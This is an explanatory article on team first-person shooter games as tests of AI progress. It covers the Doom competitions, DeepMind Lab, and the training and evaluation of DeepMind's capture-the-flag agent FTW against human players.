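# Team first-person video games as tests of AI progress

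## What does it mean to test an AI agent in a team first-person game?

A first-person video game shows its world through the eyes of one character. In team versions, two sides compete on a shared map, either by eliminating each other or by completing a task such as stealing the other side's flag. *Doom* (1993) made the genre popular, and *Quake III Arena* (1999) became a model for many later multiplayer games. Since 2016, researchers have used such games to test AI. They have a program control a character and measure how well it finds its way, reacts and works with others.

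The best-known result dates from July 2018, when the AI company DeepMind reported that its program had beaten people at a version of Quake III. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) described the work as a step "closer to the goal of human-level intelligence". Whether winning a game can support that claim depends a good deal on what the game requires of its players.

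### One moment of play

DeepMind's test used capture the flag. Each team has a flag at its base. To score, a player touches the other team's flag to pick it up, carries it home and touches their own flag, which has to be there for the capture to count. Players can also tag opponents with a gadget they carry. A tagged player goes back to base after a delay and drops the flag if they were carrying it. The flag's owners can then touch it to return it to their base, or the other team can touch it to pick it up again. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

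Suppose you have just taken the enemy flag and are running home through a maze of corridors. Your screen shows the 90 degrees in front of you and a few status signs, which show that your own flag is gone, so you cannot score yet. An opponent has it, but you don't know where they are, or whether your teammate is chasing them or is out of play after being tagged. You could turn to check a doorway on your left, but you would lose sight of the corridor ahead, and if you run past it, someone could tag you from the side.

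A player also has to steer throughout the game. In DeepMind's test, each agent took 4,500 elementary actions in a five-minute game, or 15 a second. Each action combined six choices: how far to turn, whether to look up or down, whether to step sideways, whether to move forwards or back, whether to tag and whether to jump. That gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 possible actions. The agents could not message each other outside the game, so they had to coordinate through what they could see.

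### Agents, policies and how they learn

An agent is a program that receives observations of a game and chooses actions in it. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) describes a very simple shooter example. The agent stands in a rectangular room in Doom with a monster somewhere along the opposite wall. It receives the screen as a colour image of 60 by 45 pixels and has three buttons: left, right and shoot. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network that uses the image to estimate the value of each of the eight possible button combinations. The agent mostly presses the combination with the highest estimated value.

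Kempka and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Killing the monster earned 101 points, each missed shot cost 5 and every action cost 1, so an agent that needed ten actions and missed once finished with 86. It began by pressing buttons at random and gradually came to favour the presses that had led to higher totals. In symbols, the aim is a policy that maximises the expected value of

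r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Kempka and colleagues set it to 0.99.

In behavioural cloning, an agent learns without a reward by copying what people did in the same situation. ViZDoom, the software that Kempka and colleagues wrote for such experiments, has a mode in which a person plays Doom while the program receives the screen image and the person's actions. A network can then learn to predict the actions from the images.

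In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so it needs neither human recordings nor a ready-made opponent. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, trained one of their agents for a two-against-two shooting game in which teams fight to hold a zone on the map. They were concerned that agents trained only through self-play can learn to exploit each other and still do badly against anyone else, so they followed 15 million steps of self-play with 15 million more steps against a simple hand-written team.

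Such a hand-written player is called a scripted bot. Hösch and colleagues, most of them at the games company Electronic Arts, also wrote a better one for comparison. It checks its rules in order: retreat if health is low, defend the zone if in or near it, attack any visible enemy, otherwise head for the zone. The bots that come with Quake III are also scripted, and they read the map and the full state of the game directly, so they can know what is behind walls. Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski complained in *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) that 25 years after Doom, bots in newer shooters still had to "cheat" in this way. A win over a scripted bot is hard to interpret because the bot knows more than any human player could and never learns from its losses.

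A held-out test checks an agent on material that its designers kept out of training. In DeepMind's experiment, a random number called the seed determined the layout of each map, and the researchers reserved some seeds for evaluation. Without that precaution, an agent could do well by memorising one map. The test is still limited, because a new map in the same game has the same rules, controls and goal.

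### Why it looked harder than Atari or Go

By the spring of 2016, two popular tests of AI were becoming less useful. Kempka and colleagues noted that the best learning programs already outscored people on average across the Atari 2600 games, simple console games from decades earlier. That March, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Shooters looked like a good next test for several reasons, though some were stronger than others.

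The clearest difference from Go, where both players see every stone, is that a player in a first-person game sees only part of the map. In a shooter, an empty corridor looks the same whether an opponent is around the corner or at the far end of the map, so the agent can't reliably choose the right action from the current image alone. Its policy has to use the whole history of observations, which requires memory. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

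A team shooter also tests whether an agent can act in time. A Go board stays the same while a program searches through possible continuations, but opponents in a shooter keep moving. As *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out, a chance to hit or dodge may last only briefly, so a sound decision can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. A shooter also requires far more decisions. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) puts a game of Go at about 150 steps and a game of capture the flag at 4,500. The number of options at each step differs much less, since Go also offers hundreds of moves per turn.

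The learning problem is less stable when the other players are learning too. An Atari game responds to a given action in the same way throughout training. In a team game, the result of an action depends on what the other players do, and that changes as they learn. An agent may learn that the left-hand corridor is the safe way home, and its opponents may then learn to wait there. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, called this "an immensely difficult problem". A Go program in self-play also faces an opponent that keeps improving, but it has only one opponent, no teammate, and a view of the whole board.

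Finally, the reward that matters comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The whole team shares this single number for thousands of actions, so an agent can't tell from it which player earned the result. Discounting also shrinks distant rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and one 4,500 steps away for almost nothing. An agent that DeepMind trained on the final result alone learned nothing. DeepMind's successful agent, For The Win (FTW), also used the points that the game awards for events such as picking up a flag. In Go the reward also comes late, but after a thirtieth as many steps.

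Some of these difficulties were familiar from Go, but it was new for an agent to face all of them at once, in a world it had to perceive through images.

### Doom and Quake as laboratories

Researchers had experimented with shooters before 2016, including Unreal Tournament, Counter-Strike and Quake III. According to Kempka and colleagues, the agents in those studies worked from high-level information, such as the positions of walls and enemies, that human players usually cannot get. Their platform, ViZDoom, instead gives the agent the contents of the screen. It runs on a modernised version of Doom's original engine, the software that simulates and draws the game. On request, it can also supply the player's health and ammunition as numbers, the distance to whatever each pixel shows and, in later versions, labels for the objects in view and a map from above. In the competitions that Wydmuch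 and colleagues organised, agents could use only the ordinary screen.

Kempka and colleagues considered Quake III as a base but reluctantly rejected it because it lacked scripting tools and had an awkward client-server design. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's platform, which does run on the Quake III engine, with new artwork and its own scripting layer. At each step the agent receives the pixels of its first-person view and a reward, which is in effect the level's score. It can also receive depth and its own velocity, but in the team's experience pixels and reward were enough for training. In some of the original levels, the agent played laser tag against scripted bots and scored one point per tag. In two of these levels, the bots' colour and texture changed between games so that the agent could not learn to spot opponents by colour.

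DeepMind Lab and ViZDoom can both pause the game after each observation until the agent supplies its next action. ViZDoom also has a real-time mode that runs at Doom's normal 35 frames a second, in which a slow agent misses frames. Pausing makes training practical, and when ViZDoom does not have to keep real time, it can draw up to 7,000 small frames a second, about 200 times normal speed. But pausing also removes the need to act quickly, one of the difficulties that made shooters attractive as a test, so it matters whether an agent played against people in real time. In DeepMind's matches, the agents ran in real time on the same desktop computers that the human players used.

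An agent's inputs matter just as much. Each agent in the study by Hösch and colleagues receives 20 numbers rather than images. These include the distance and angle to the goal, its teammate and any visible enemies. That design is reasonable for a games company that wants good opponents. The study does test coordination, but it can't show whether an agent is able to find an enemy in an image.

### What a milestone is

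A milestone is a dated result, stated against a human reference, that others cite as a mark of progress. The Quake III result meets this definition. DeepMind announced it on 3 July 2018, and the human reference was 40 people with experience of first-person games. Fortune (2018) immediately reported "human-level performance", and the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), a yearly survey of the field, listed the result among its "Human-Level Performance Milestones", alongside chess in 1997 and Go in 2016.

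"Human-level" is meaningful only with a description of the humans and the conditions they played under. In this case, people with experience of such games played in teams of two on computer-generated maps in a modified version of Quake III. The result might be different with other players, team sizes, maps or versions of the game.

In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, Volz and Naujoks (2020) distinguish milestones from benchmarks. A milestone challenge poses one problem in one environment under fixed constraints, while a benchmark is a set of varied tests that shows where a method is strong or weak. They grant that milestones are impressive and spur research, but argue that they support few conclusions about the methods involved, partly because there is usually only one successful system and running it again costs too much. The AI Index warned that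 the achievements on its own list "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks".

### From 2016 to 2026

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats strong play within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. The early results below all show strong play within one game. From 2024, the emphasis shifts to agents that can play many games, though mostly without teammates.

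- 2016: ViZDoom appears in the spring and DeepMind Lab in December. Learning agents meet in the first Visual Doom AI Competition.
- 2017: The Doom competition runs a second time. Its organisers conclude that the agents cannot yet compete successfully with people.
- 2018: DeepMind reports that its FTW agent beats people at capture the flag in a modified Quake III.
- 2019: The journal *Science* publishes the FTW work, and DeepMind extends its methods to the full game, with more modes and professionally played maps.
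- 2024: DeepMind's SIMA learns to follow instructions across a range of 3D worlds.
- 2025: SIMA 2 adds what *GTAGym* (2026) describes as higher-level reasoning and self-improvement. *Game-TARS* (2025) presents an agent that plays different games through the same basic keyboard and mouse actions.
- 2026: In January *NitroGen* (2026) applies behavioural cloning to public gameplay videos from a large number of games. In June Hösch and colleagues report that human teams win most matches against agents under the direction of a language model. In October Wang and colleagues release a multiplayer shooter that tests models able to take in both images and text, and that keeps running while they work out their next move.

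## What does capture the flag test that deathmatch does not?

In deathmatch, every player fights every other player, and each kill scores a point called a frag. Before DeepMind worked on capture the flag, two public competitions had tested learning agents at deathmatch in Doom. The best agents in those competitions still lacked several abilities that capture the flag requires.

### The Doom competitions

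The Visual Doom AI Competition was held at an academic games conference in 2016 and 2017. Its organisers, Wydmuch and colleagues, let entrants train their agents however they liked, including with extra maps, depth information or Doom's own scripted bots. Matches ran in real time, and agents received only the screen image and the figures a human player also sees, such as health and ammunition. An agent's score was the number of opponents it killed minus the number of times it killed itself. One 2016 entry, Ivomi, killed 149 opponents and itself 727 times, for a score of −578.

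The competition had two tracks each year. On the first, agents fought with rocket launchers on a map they knew in advance. A rocket's blast can also kill whoever fired it, which explains Ivomi's score. On the second, agents started with pistols on maps they had never seen and had to find better weapons, armour and medical kits.

| Track | Winner | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, known map | F1, 559 | Arnold, 413 | Clyde, 393 |
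| 2016, unseen maps | IntelAct, 256 | Arnold, 164 | TUHO, 51 |
| 2017, known map | Marvin, 248 | Arnold2, 245 | Axon, 215 |
| 2017, unseen maps | Arnold4, 275 | YanShi, 273 | IntelAct, 221 |

The totals for 2016 and 2017 are not comparable, because in 2017 the organisers played fewer matches and made agents wait ten seconds after each death. The organisers also entered the 2016 winners again in 2017, and those agents' results are a better sign of progress. F1 came fifth on the known map with 164 frags, and IntelAct came third on the unseen maps.

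Bots could place highly without playing well all round. On the unseen maps of 2016, Arnold died 5 times, against 83 for the winner. Arnold's makers had programmed it to crouch constantly, and none of its opponents could aim up or down. The organisers disabled crouching the next year. Marvin won the known-map track in 2017 despite mediocre shooting. Its attacks did damage 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent for Arnold2. But Marvin picked up about two and a half times as many medical kits and pieces of armour as Arnold2, and it died less often than any other entry.

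The organisers' verdict that agents could not yet compete with people rests on one organiser, who could beat all the 2017 entries consistently and by a wide margin, though with some effort. This was not a formal match, and they published no score. Still, the agents' play makes the verdict easy to believe. Arnold4 won its track although it fired about 45 per cent of its shots with no opponent in view, which Wydmuch and colleagues say people almost never do. Agents also ignored opponents who had just left the screen, whereas a person would have chased them.

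These failings had little effect on deathmatch scores. The organisers judged that on the known map of 2016, an agent could be fairly effective by moving at random and aiming well. On the unseen maps of 2017, an entry called Turmio moved at less than half the average speed of the top two and still scored 164 frags. The maps were small, so agents kept meeting opponents. The original Arnold was built for this kind of game, with one network that aimed when an enemy was visible and another that moved the agent around when none was. It did not need to know where anything was. Wydmuch and colleagues called deathmatch relatively easy compared with Doom's single-player levels, in which a player has to find keys and switches, and they moved one of the 2018 tracks to levels of that kind.

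### The rules of capture the flag

In capture the flag, only captures count towards the result, and equal captures make a draw. A team can capture only while its own flag is at its base. Tags help by sending opponents back to their base and making carriers drop the flag. After a capture, the captured flag returns to its own base. In the original game, a dropped flag also returns by itself if nobody touches it for a while (van Waveren, 2001, *The Quake III Arena Bot*).

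Each player in Quake III also has a personal score. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, a player earns 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging a flag carrier, and 1 for tagging any other opponent, picking up the enemy flag or returning their own. These points do not decide the match, so a player could tag opponents 20 times and have the highest score in a match their team loses 1–0.

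DeepMind's indoor maps were mazes with a base at each end. The red team's base was red, the blue team's base was blue, the corridors were yellow and the other rooms were grey. An agent had to find its way to the enemy base, but the colours made it easy to tell when it had arrived.

### When both flags are gone

In capture the flag, a team can score only while its own flag is at home, which can create a stand-off that has no equivalent in deathmatch. If a Red player has carried the blue flag home and a Blue player has carried the red flag home, neither can score. The timer that returns dropped flags doesn't help, because players are holding both flags.

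To break the deadlock, Red's other player has to cross the map and tag the Blue carrier, who then drops the red flag in or near the blue base. Red's attacker must then touch the flag before either Blue player does. The tagged player will soon reappear at the same base, close to the flag, and Blue's second player may be nearby. If the attacker gets there first, the flag returns to the red base at once, and the teammate waiting there with the blue flag can score immediately.

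In most cases each side needs one player to keep the stolen flag safe and another to recover its own. If the Red carrier joins the attack, nobody is at home to score when Red's flag comes back, and if Blue tags the carrier near the blue base, Blue can recover its flag within seconds. If both Red players stay at home, the stand-off continues. That suits the team that is ahead, since the clock is running, so the team that is behind has to take the risks.

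Van Waveren, who designed Quake III's scripted bots, gave the individual bots no special team goals for team deathmatch. They collect items and fight much as they would alone, though a leader sends them out in small groups. For capture the flag, he added goals such as escorting a flag carrier and recovering a stolen flag. The leader, which can be a bot, gives different orders depending on where the flags are.

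| Where the flags are | Who can score | Orders from the bot leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both at base | Nobody until someone steals one | Some attack, the rest defend |
| Enemy flag taken | Our team | Some escort the carrier, the rest defend |
| Our flag taken | The other team | Several recover our flag and go for theirs, ideally with some on defence |
| Both taken | Nobody | Some recover our flag, others guard the base for its return |

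These roles can change in a moment. A bot ordered to follow a teammate will abandon that order and run home to score if it picks up the enemy flag. DeepMind's agents had no leader and exchanged no messages, so each had to judge what needed doing from its own view.

### What good aim can replace

A player who never misses would need little else in deathmatch, even with a teammate who stands still. In capture the flag, perfect aim would make some of the other demands much easier to meet, but it would not remove them all.

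Capture the flag tests navigation even when a player shoots well. Someone has to reach the enemy flag and bring it back, and tagging opponents does not shorten the route. A good shooter with a useless teammate has to do this alone.

Memory for places becomes less important when the opponents are out of play, because a player who forgets the route can search for it again and the delay does little harm. Remembering the route is valuable against opponents who fight back, and the FTW agent's use of memory fits this. Jaderberg and colleagues found that once the agent had discovered the entrances to both bases, it mostly retrieved memories it had stored at those entrances. This finding doesn't show how many games the agent won by using those memories.

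Good aim removes the need to choose a role more completely than it removes the game's other demands. A player who can tag both opponents at will can steal the flag, recover their own and defend the base in turn, without dividing the work. Dividing it matters when teams are evenly matched, and there is some evidence that the FTW agents learned to do so. The researchers sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types of behaviour. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common towards the end. Jaderberg and colleagues take the decline in following as a sign that the agents had learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. That is plausible, since two players in the same corridor leave their base empty. But these counts show only how often each behaviour occurred, not whether one agent defended because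 it had seen the other attack.

Assigning credit for a delayed result is a problem in training more than in play. Tagging is easy to reward because the point arrives at once. Defence is harder to reward because a player who guards a doorway that nobody attacks earns nothing, even if the guard deterred an attack. Quake III's standard scoring also deducts nothing when the other team captures a flag, so an agent trained on it has no direct reason to prevent captures. The FTW agents could adjust the value they placed on each event. Late in training they had doubled the penalty for an enemy capture, at about the time they began to defend more.

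### Fetch: the same game without opponents

Jaderberg and colleagues removed the other team to measure teamwork and navigation without the fighting. In this game, called fetch, two copies of the same agent collected flags on indoor maps they had not seen before. Most of the agents had trained only on capture the flag, but two versions had trained on fetch itself. The researchers ran 10,000 matches in all.

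| Player | Flags per match after training on capture the flag | Flags per match after training on fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bots (no training) | 14 | – |
| Self-play, rewarded with the standard points | 9 | – |
| Population-based training, rewarded with the standard points | 14 | – |
| FTW without its two timescales | 23 | 30 |
| Full FTW | 37 | 44 |

Population-based training means training many agents at once and replacing weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. The full agent's network works on two timescales, with one part updating at every step and another updating more slowly.

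If a fetch match lasted the usual five minutes, the full agent's team scored about once every eight seconds. Good shooting can't explain this, because there were no opponents to shoot. Aim and reaction time also seem to matter little in fetch, since the scripted bots' skill levels differ greatly in both, yet all levels did about equally well.

Two players can cooperate in fetch even though only one of them can carry the flag at a time. A lone runner makes one capture per round trip. The flag reappears at the enemy base at the moment of capture, so a partner waiting there can set off with it immediately while the first player goes back to wait. Each one-way trip then produces a capture, so a perfect relay doubles the score. The full agent scored 1.6 times as many flags as the version without two timescales, and the researchers credit a coordination strategy that only the full agent learned.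 In the ordinary game, too, only agents with two timescales waited in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. A relay could explain most of the gap.

The researchers report no score for a single player, so we can't tell how much of the 37 came from cooperation and how much from efficient routes. The partner was also a copy of the same agent, which makes its behaviour unusually easy to coordinate with. The scripted bots' 14 is a poor measure of navigation, since they have the whole map from the start. Their low score may come from following rules designed for a game with opponents, such as leaving one bot at home to defend.

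The full agent scored 37 on fetch without ever having practised it, 84 per cent of its score with practice. It also beat the version without two timescales that had trained on fetch, which scored 30. So the agent had already learned most of what it needed for fetch while other players were trying to stop it.

### Other objective modes

Map-makers have long known that objectives change how a shooter plays. *Design for All Team Arena Game Types*, a guide to making maps for Quake III's team expansion, warns that balanced capture-the-flag maps do not make good team deathmatch maps. The expansion also added several objective modes, each with slightly different demands.

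In Harvester, a skull appears at the centre of the map whenever a player dies, according to the video-game reference site Giant Bomb. Opponents collect these skulls and carry them to the dead player's base, where each one scores a point. Players can also remove skulls of their own team's colour by running over them. Good shooting matters more than in capture the flag because it creates the skulls, but it scores no points unless someone delivers them. Players also have to decide when to deliver. A player with three skulls can deliver them now or wait for a fourth, which gives the other team more time to react.

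One Flag CTF removes the stand-off by using a single neutral flag, which starts in the middle and which a team must take to the enemy base to score. Only one team can carry the flag at a time, so the team that has it mostly attacks while the other mostly defends. An agent would still need to navigate and protect a carrier, but it would never have to hold one flag while trying to recover another.

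In Counter-Strike's bomb-defusal mode, the attackers try to plant a bomb at one of two sites, and the defenders try to stop them or defuse it. The defenders have to guess where the attack will come, and a player who dies stays out until the next round, so mistakes matter more than in capture the flag. But a team can also win a round by killing everyone on the other side, except that once the bomb is planted, the defenders must still defuse it. A team with excellent aim can therefore win many rounds with little use of the objective, which makes this mode a weaker test of the other skills than it first appears.

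Unequal roles also make results harder to compare, because a map may favour one side. ET: Legacy's *Game Manual* describes one remedy, called Stopwatch mode. One team attacks and tries to complete its objectives as fast as possible, then the teams swap and the other has to beat that time. DeepMind dealt with the problem in its indoor maps by making the two halves of each map mirror each other through its centre.

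### What a win cannot separate

A win in any of these modes combines the effects of several skills and several players into one result. Aim is the hardest skill to isolate because it makes everything else easier. A team that wins its fights has more time to find the flag and fewer opponents to guard against. The FTW agents' tagging attempts hit 80 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the human players, so the agents' wins alone can't show how much teamwork contributed.

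A win also doesn't show whether two players cooperated or were just strong individually. If both are faster than their opponents and run for the flag whenever they can, they may win comfortably without taking account of each other. One way to test for cooperation is to replace one of them with a weaker or unfamiliar partner and see whether the other changes what it does.

The result also depends on the opponents. Arnold's crouch worked because the other agents in 2016 could not aim downwards, and it would have helped far less against people, who can. An agent trained and tested against a narrow group of players may likewise have found a weakness in that group, and more games against the same players would only repeat the result.

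## How was the capture-the-flag agent trained?

To keep their agents from specialising in one map or one set of players, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once, mixed them as teammates and opponents, and changed the map from game to game. Each agent learned from its own set of rewards, which the training process gradually adjusted to produce more wins. In a 2019 summary for general readers, the researchers describe the agents as learning everything from whether their team won each match. That description omits several things the researchers supplied, which partly determine how impressive the result is.

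### What the agent received

The agent received an image of 84 by 84 pixels fifteen times a second, showing its first-person view and the status signs. It then chose one of 540 combined actions, which the game repeated for four frames. The researchers had simplified the controls so that the agent could turn left or right at only two speeds, whereas a Quake III player can turn by any amount. The agent had no map and no recordings of human play to copy.

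The agent also received game points whenever one of 13 events happened, such as a teammate picking up the enemy flag. Each event had a unique point value, which a look-up table converted into a reward. The agent never saw the list of events, but its network took the latest reward as an input, along with the image and its own last action. The agent could therefore detect from the reward that its teammate had just picked up the flag on the far side of the map. This was probably a small advantage, since human players get much the same information from the status signs.

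The researchers used a program that generated a new indoor maze for each game, in one of two sizes, and rotated it by a random angle so that agents could not use the painted sky to navigate. For the outdoor version, they generated 1,000 hilly landscapes in advance and kept ten for tests.

### Thirteen rewards

The table shows whether the researchers made each event a reward (+) or a penalty (−), with the standard Quake III points in brackets.

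| Event | By the agent | By its teammate | By an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag | + (6) | + (5) | − (0) |
| Picking up a flag | + (1) | + (0) | − (0) |
| Returning a flag | + (1) | + (0) | − (0) |
| Tagging a flag carrier | + (2) | no event | − (0), if the agent is the carrier |
| Tagging a player without a flag | + (1) | no event | − (0), if the agent is that player |

Each agent started with its own random reward sizes, between 0.1 and 10, which training then changed in steps of 20 per cent. These steps could not turn a reward into a penalty or a penalty into a reward, so no agent had to discover that conceding a capture is bad. The agents still had to learn how much each event should count and how to bring about the good ones.

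### Learning in two loops

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. It looks for a policy π that maximises

J_inner = E[w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …]

where ρₜ is the game-point signal at step t, w is the agent's table of rewards and E is the average over many games. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, an agent learned mostly from what happened within the next several seconds.

After every 100 steps, the game sent a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards to a program called the learner. Once the learner had 32 such records, it adjusted the network to make actions more likely if they had led to more reward than the network predicted. The learner also trained the network to predict rewards from short runs of images and to find actions that change what is on the screen. These two side tasks helped the network learn when rewards were rare.

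The outer loop adjusts the rewards themselves, along with training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each update. It tries to maximise

J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins)

where φ stands for the settings and the agent plays the policy that the inner loop produced with w and φ. A draw counts as a win for one side at random.

If an agent's reward for picking up the flag is too high, it may rarely carry the flag home, and so score well by its own rewards but still lose. The outer loop then replaces its rewards with those of an agent that wins more often. In DeepMind's experiment, the reward for picking up the enemy flag started high and later fell, while the reward for tagging doubled. A high pickup reward probably helps most early in training, before agents have learned to visit the enemy base.

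### A population of 30

The outer loop selected among a population of agents, using a method that *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) had applied to Atari games and DeepMind Lab levels, among other tasks. Unlike in those games, an agent's score in capture the flag depended on how well the other agents played, so the population supplied teammates and opponents as well as candidates for selection.

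For each training game, the program picked one agent at random, then picked three others, favoring those of similar skill. It estimated skill using a rating based on earlier results. An agent that the first was expected to beat five times in six was about a seventh as likely to be picked as one of equal skill. Close matches are useful because agents learn little from a game whose result is certain. The program then divided the four agents between the teams at random.

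Every so often, the program compared an agent with another member of the population. An agent that was too weak copied the other's network, rewards and settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. The agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again, which gave it time to learn under its new rewards.

It is unclear how weak an agent had to be before it copied a stronger one. Jaderberg and colleagues write that copying took place if an agent's estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%". Taken literally, this means that an agent that won 60 per cent of its games against another would copy the weaker one. They may have meant that an agent copied any rival with at least a 70 per cent chance of beating it. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) repeats the 70 per cent figure without resolving the ambiguity.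 The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because frequent copying can quickly fill a population with near-identical agents. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the agents diverse as a limitation. They also call the selection greedy, meaning that it favours whatever wins now over rewards that might help agents win after longer training.

The approach also worked in another team game. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 agents to play simulated football, two against two. An agent became a candidate for replacement if its expected win rate against another fell below 47 per cent. Over time, selection shifted the agents' rewards from immediate individual ones towards the result of the match, and the agents went from chasing the ball to cooperating to some extent. Each reward could also have its own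 discount factor, so an agent could give weight to a distant goal while treating smaller rewards as short-term. The FTW agents had to use one discount factor for all rewards.

### Two speeds and a memory

The fast and slow parts of the FTW agent are both recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next. The slow network updates once every 5 to 20 steps (about 0.3 to 1.3 seconds) and predicts the fast network's summary of the situation until the slow network's next update. The fast network revises that summary as new images arrive, but training penalizes departures from the prediction.

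This encourages the agent to keep doing what it is doing unless something important happens. While it runs home along an empty corridor, the prediction can stay roughly right for a second at a time. If an opponent steps out of a doorway, the fast network can depart from the prediction at once, and the reward from a successful tag may outweigh the penalty.

In symbols, with fₜ for the state of the fast network and sₜ for the state of the slow one:

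fₜ = F(uₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁, sₜ, Pₜ)

sₜ = S(fₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) if t is a multiple of τ; otherwise sₜ = sₜ₋₁

Here uₜ is the processed image, aₜ₋₁ the last action, rₜ₋₁ the last reward and τ the number of steps between slow updates. The slow network's prediction, Pₜ, is a probability distribution over possible summaries. The fast network produces its own distribution, Qₜ, and the agent draws the summary zₜ from it and uses that to choose an action. Training maximises

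E[R] − β·KL(Q ‖ P)

where R is the discounted total of rewards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P and is zero when they match. The outer loop tunes β, the weight of the penalty, as well as τ.

Both networks also share an external memory, where they can store information and look it up later. Early in a game on a new map, the agent mostly recalled its own recent path. Later in that game, at almost the same spot, it recalled entering the opponents' base.

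### Four years of play

Each agent trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 games. At five minutes a game, that is 2.25 million minutes, or 4.3 years of continuous play. Wan (2019), reporting for the technology site Synced, also gave a figure of roughly four years.

The whole population had nearly 130 years of experience, about 30 times as much as a single agent, and an agent could benefit from the others' experience by copying them. With four agents in each game, the population played more than 3.3 million games. DeepMind ran 1,920 games in parallel, so the training would have taken about six days at normal game speed.

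*Sample Factory* (2020) describes a later experiment that used a similar method with far less equipment. Eight agents trained on a single server and together collected about 18 years of experience in Doom. The best of them played 100 matches against the best agent from a population trained against scripted bots, winning 78, losing 3 and drawing 19. Because both agents came from populations, the result is better evidence for the value of training against other learners than for the value of copying and mutation.

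### Which parts mattered

To find out what each part contributed, Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of the agent.

| Version | Training partners | Reward | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, result only | Copies of itself | Win, draw or loss | One speed |
| Self-play with points | Copies of itself | Standard Quake III points | One speed |
| Population with points | Other agents | Standard Quake III points | One speed |
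| FTW without two speeds | Other agents | Adjusted during training | One speed |
| Full FTW | Other agents | Adjusted during training | Two speeds |

The clearest comparison is between the first two versions, which differed only in their reward. The first learned nothing, while the second learned but levelled off below the strong human players. The full agent did best, and scores in the fetch test rose with each version from the second to the last.

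The other comparisons are harder to interpret. Moving from self-play to a population changes the training partners and also allows the program to tune the settings. The adjusted rewards also differ from the standard points in two ways, because they change during training and cover seven events for which Quake III gives no points, including every penalty. An agent with sensible fixed values for all 13 events might have done nearly as well, but none of the five versions tests this. No comparison removes only the external memory, so its contribution to winning is unknown.

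### What the network knew

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether the agent's network contained information about the game that nobody had trained it to report. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. That made 200 features. For each one, they trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the answer from the states of the two recurrent networks.

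The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe for whether both flags were on the ground away from their bases scored 91 per cent for the FTW agent and 70 per cent for the self-play agent trained with points. Information about the agent's own base appeared first in training, then information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later information about tagging and the teammate.

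Some facts even had their own neuron, a single unit in the network. One neuron was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games, this information was still spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. Another neuron tracked whether an opponent had a flag, and it seems to have combined several kinds of evidence. In one sequence it responded first to the sight of the carrier, then to both opponents, and finally to the status signs once the flag was back.

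Jaderberg and colleagues call this "knowledge", meaning that a probe can recover the answer accurately, which is a weaker standard than the everyday word suggests. The status signs already show whether a flag is missing, so a network could pass some of these tests by retaining information from that part of the image. The questions about the future also cover at most the next 1.3 seconds. An agent running towards the enemy base will probably be there soon, and predicting this takes little planning.

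A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information. The neuron that activates when a teammate has the flag might guide the agent's decision to defend, or it might have no effect. Researchers could test this by forcing the neuron on or off during a game and seeing whether the agent behaves differently.

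## How is an agent's skill measured against people's?

The result of a capture-the-flag match depends on every player, so a single win is weak evidence of any one player's skill. To compare the FTW agent with people, DeepMind had to estimate each player's contribution by using results from matches with changing line-ups. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues based their claim of human-level play on this "tournament-style evaluation" in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), the version of the study published in *Science*.

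### Random teams

Jaderberg and colleagues picked both teams in their test matches at random from the players they were assessing. During training, the program had favoured players of similar skill, but in the tests an agent might play beside a copy of itself in one match and a much weaker player in the next. Good and bad partners even out over many matches, so a player whose teams keep winning is probably helping them win.

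This is a sensible way to test teamwork with strangers, because an agent that can cooperate only with copies of itself will do badly. But it makes the raw win rates easy to misread. The Verge, as quoted by the technology news site Slashdot, reported win probabilities of 74 per cent for the agents, 52 per cent for strong human players and 43 per cent for average ones. PCGamesN's *Google trained AI for four years to beat the best Quake 3* presented the first two figures as the records of all-agent and all-human teams.

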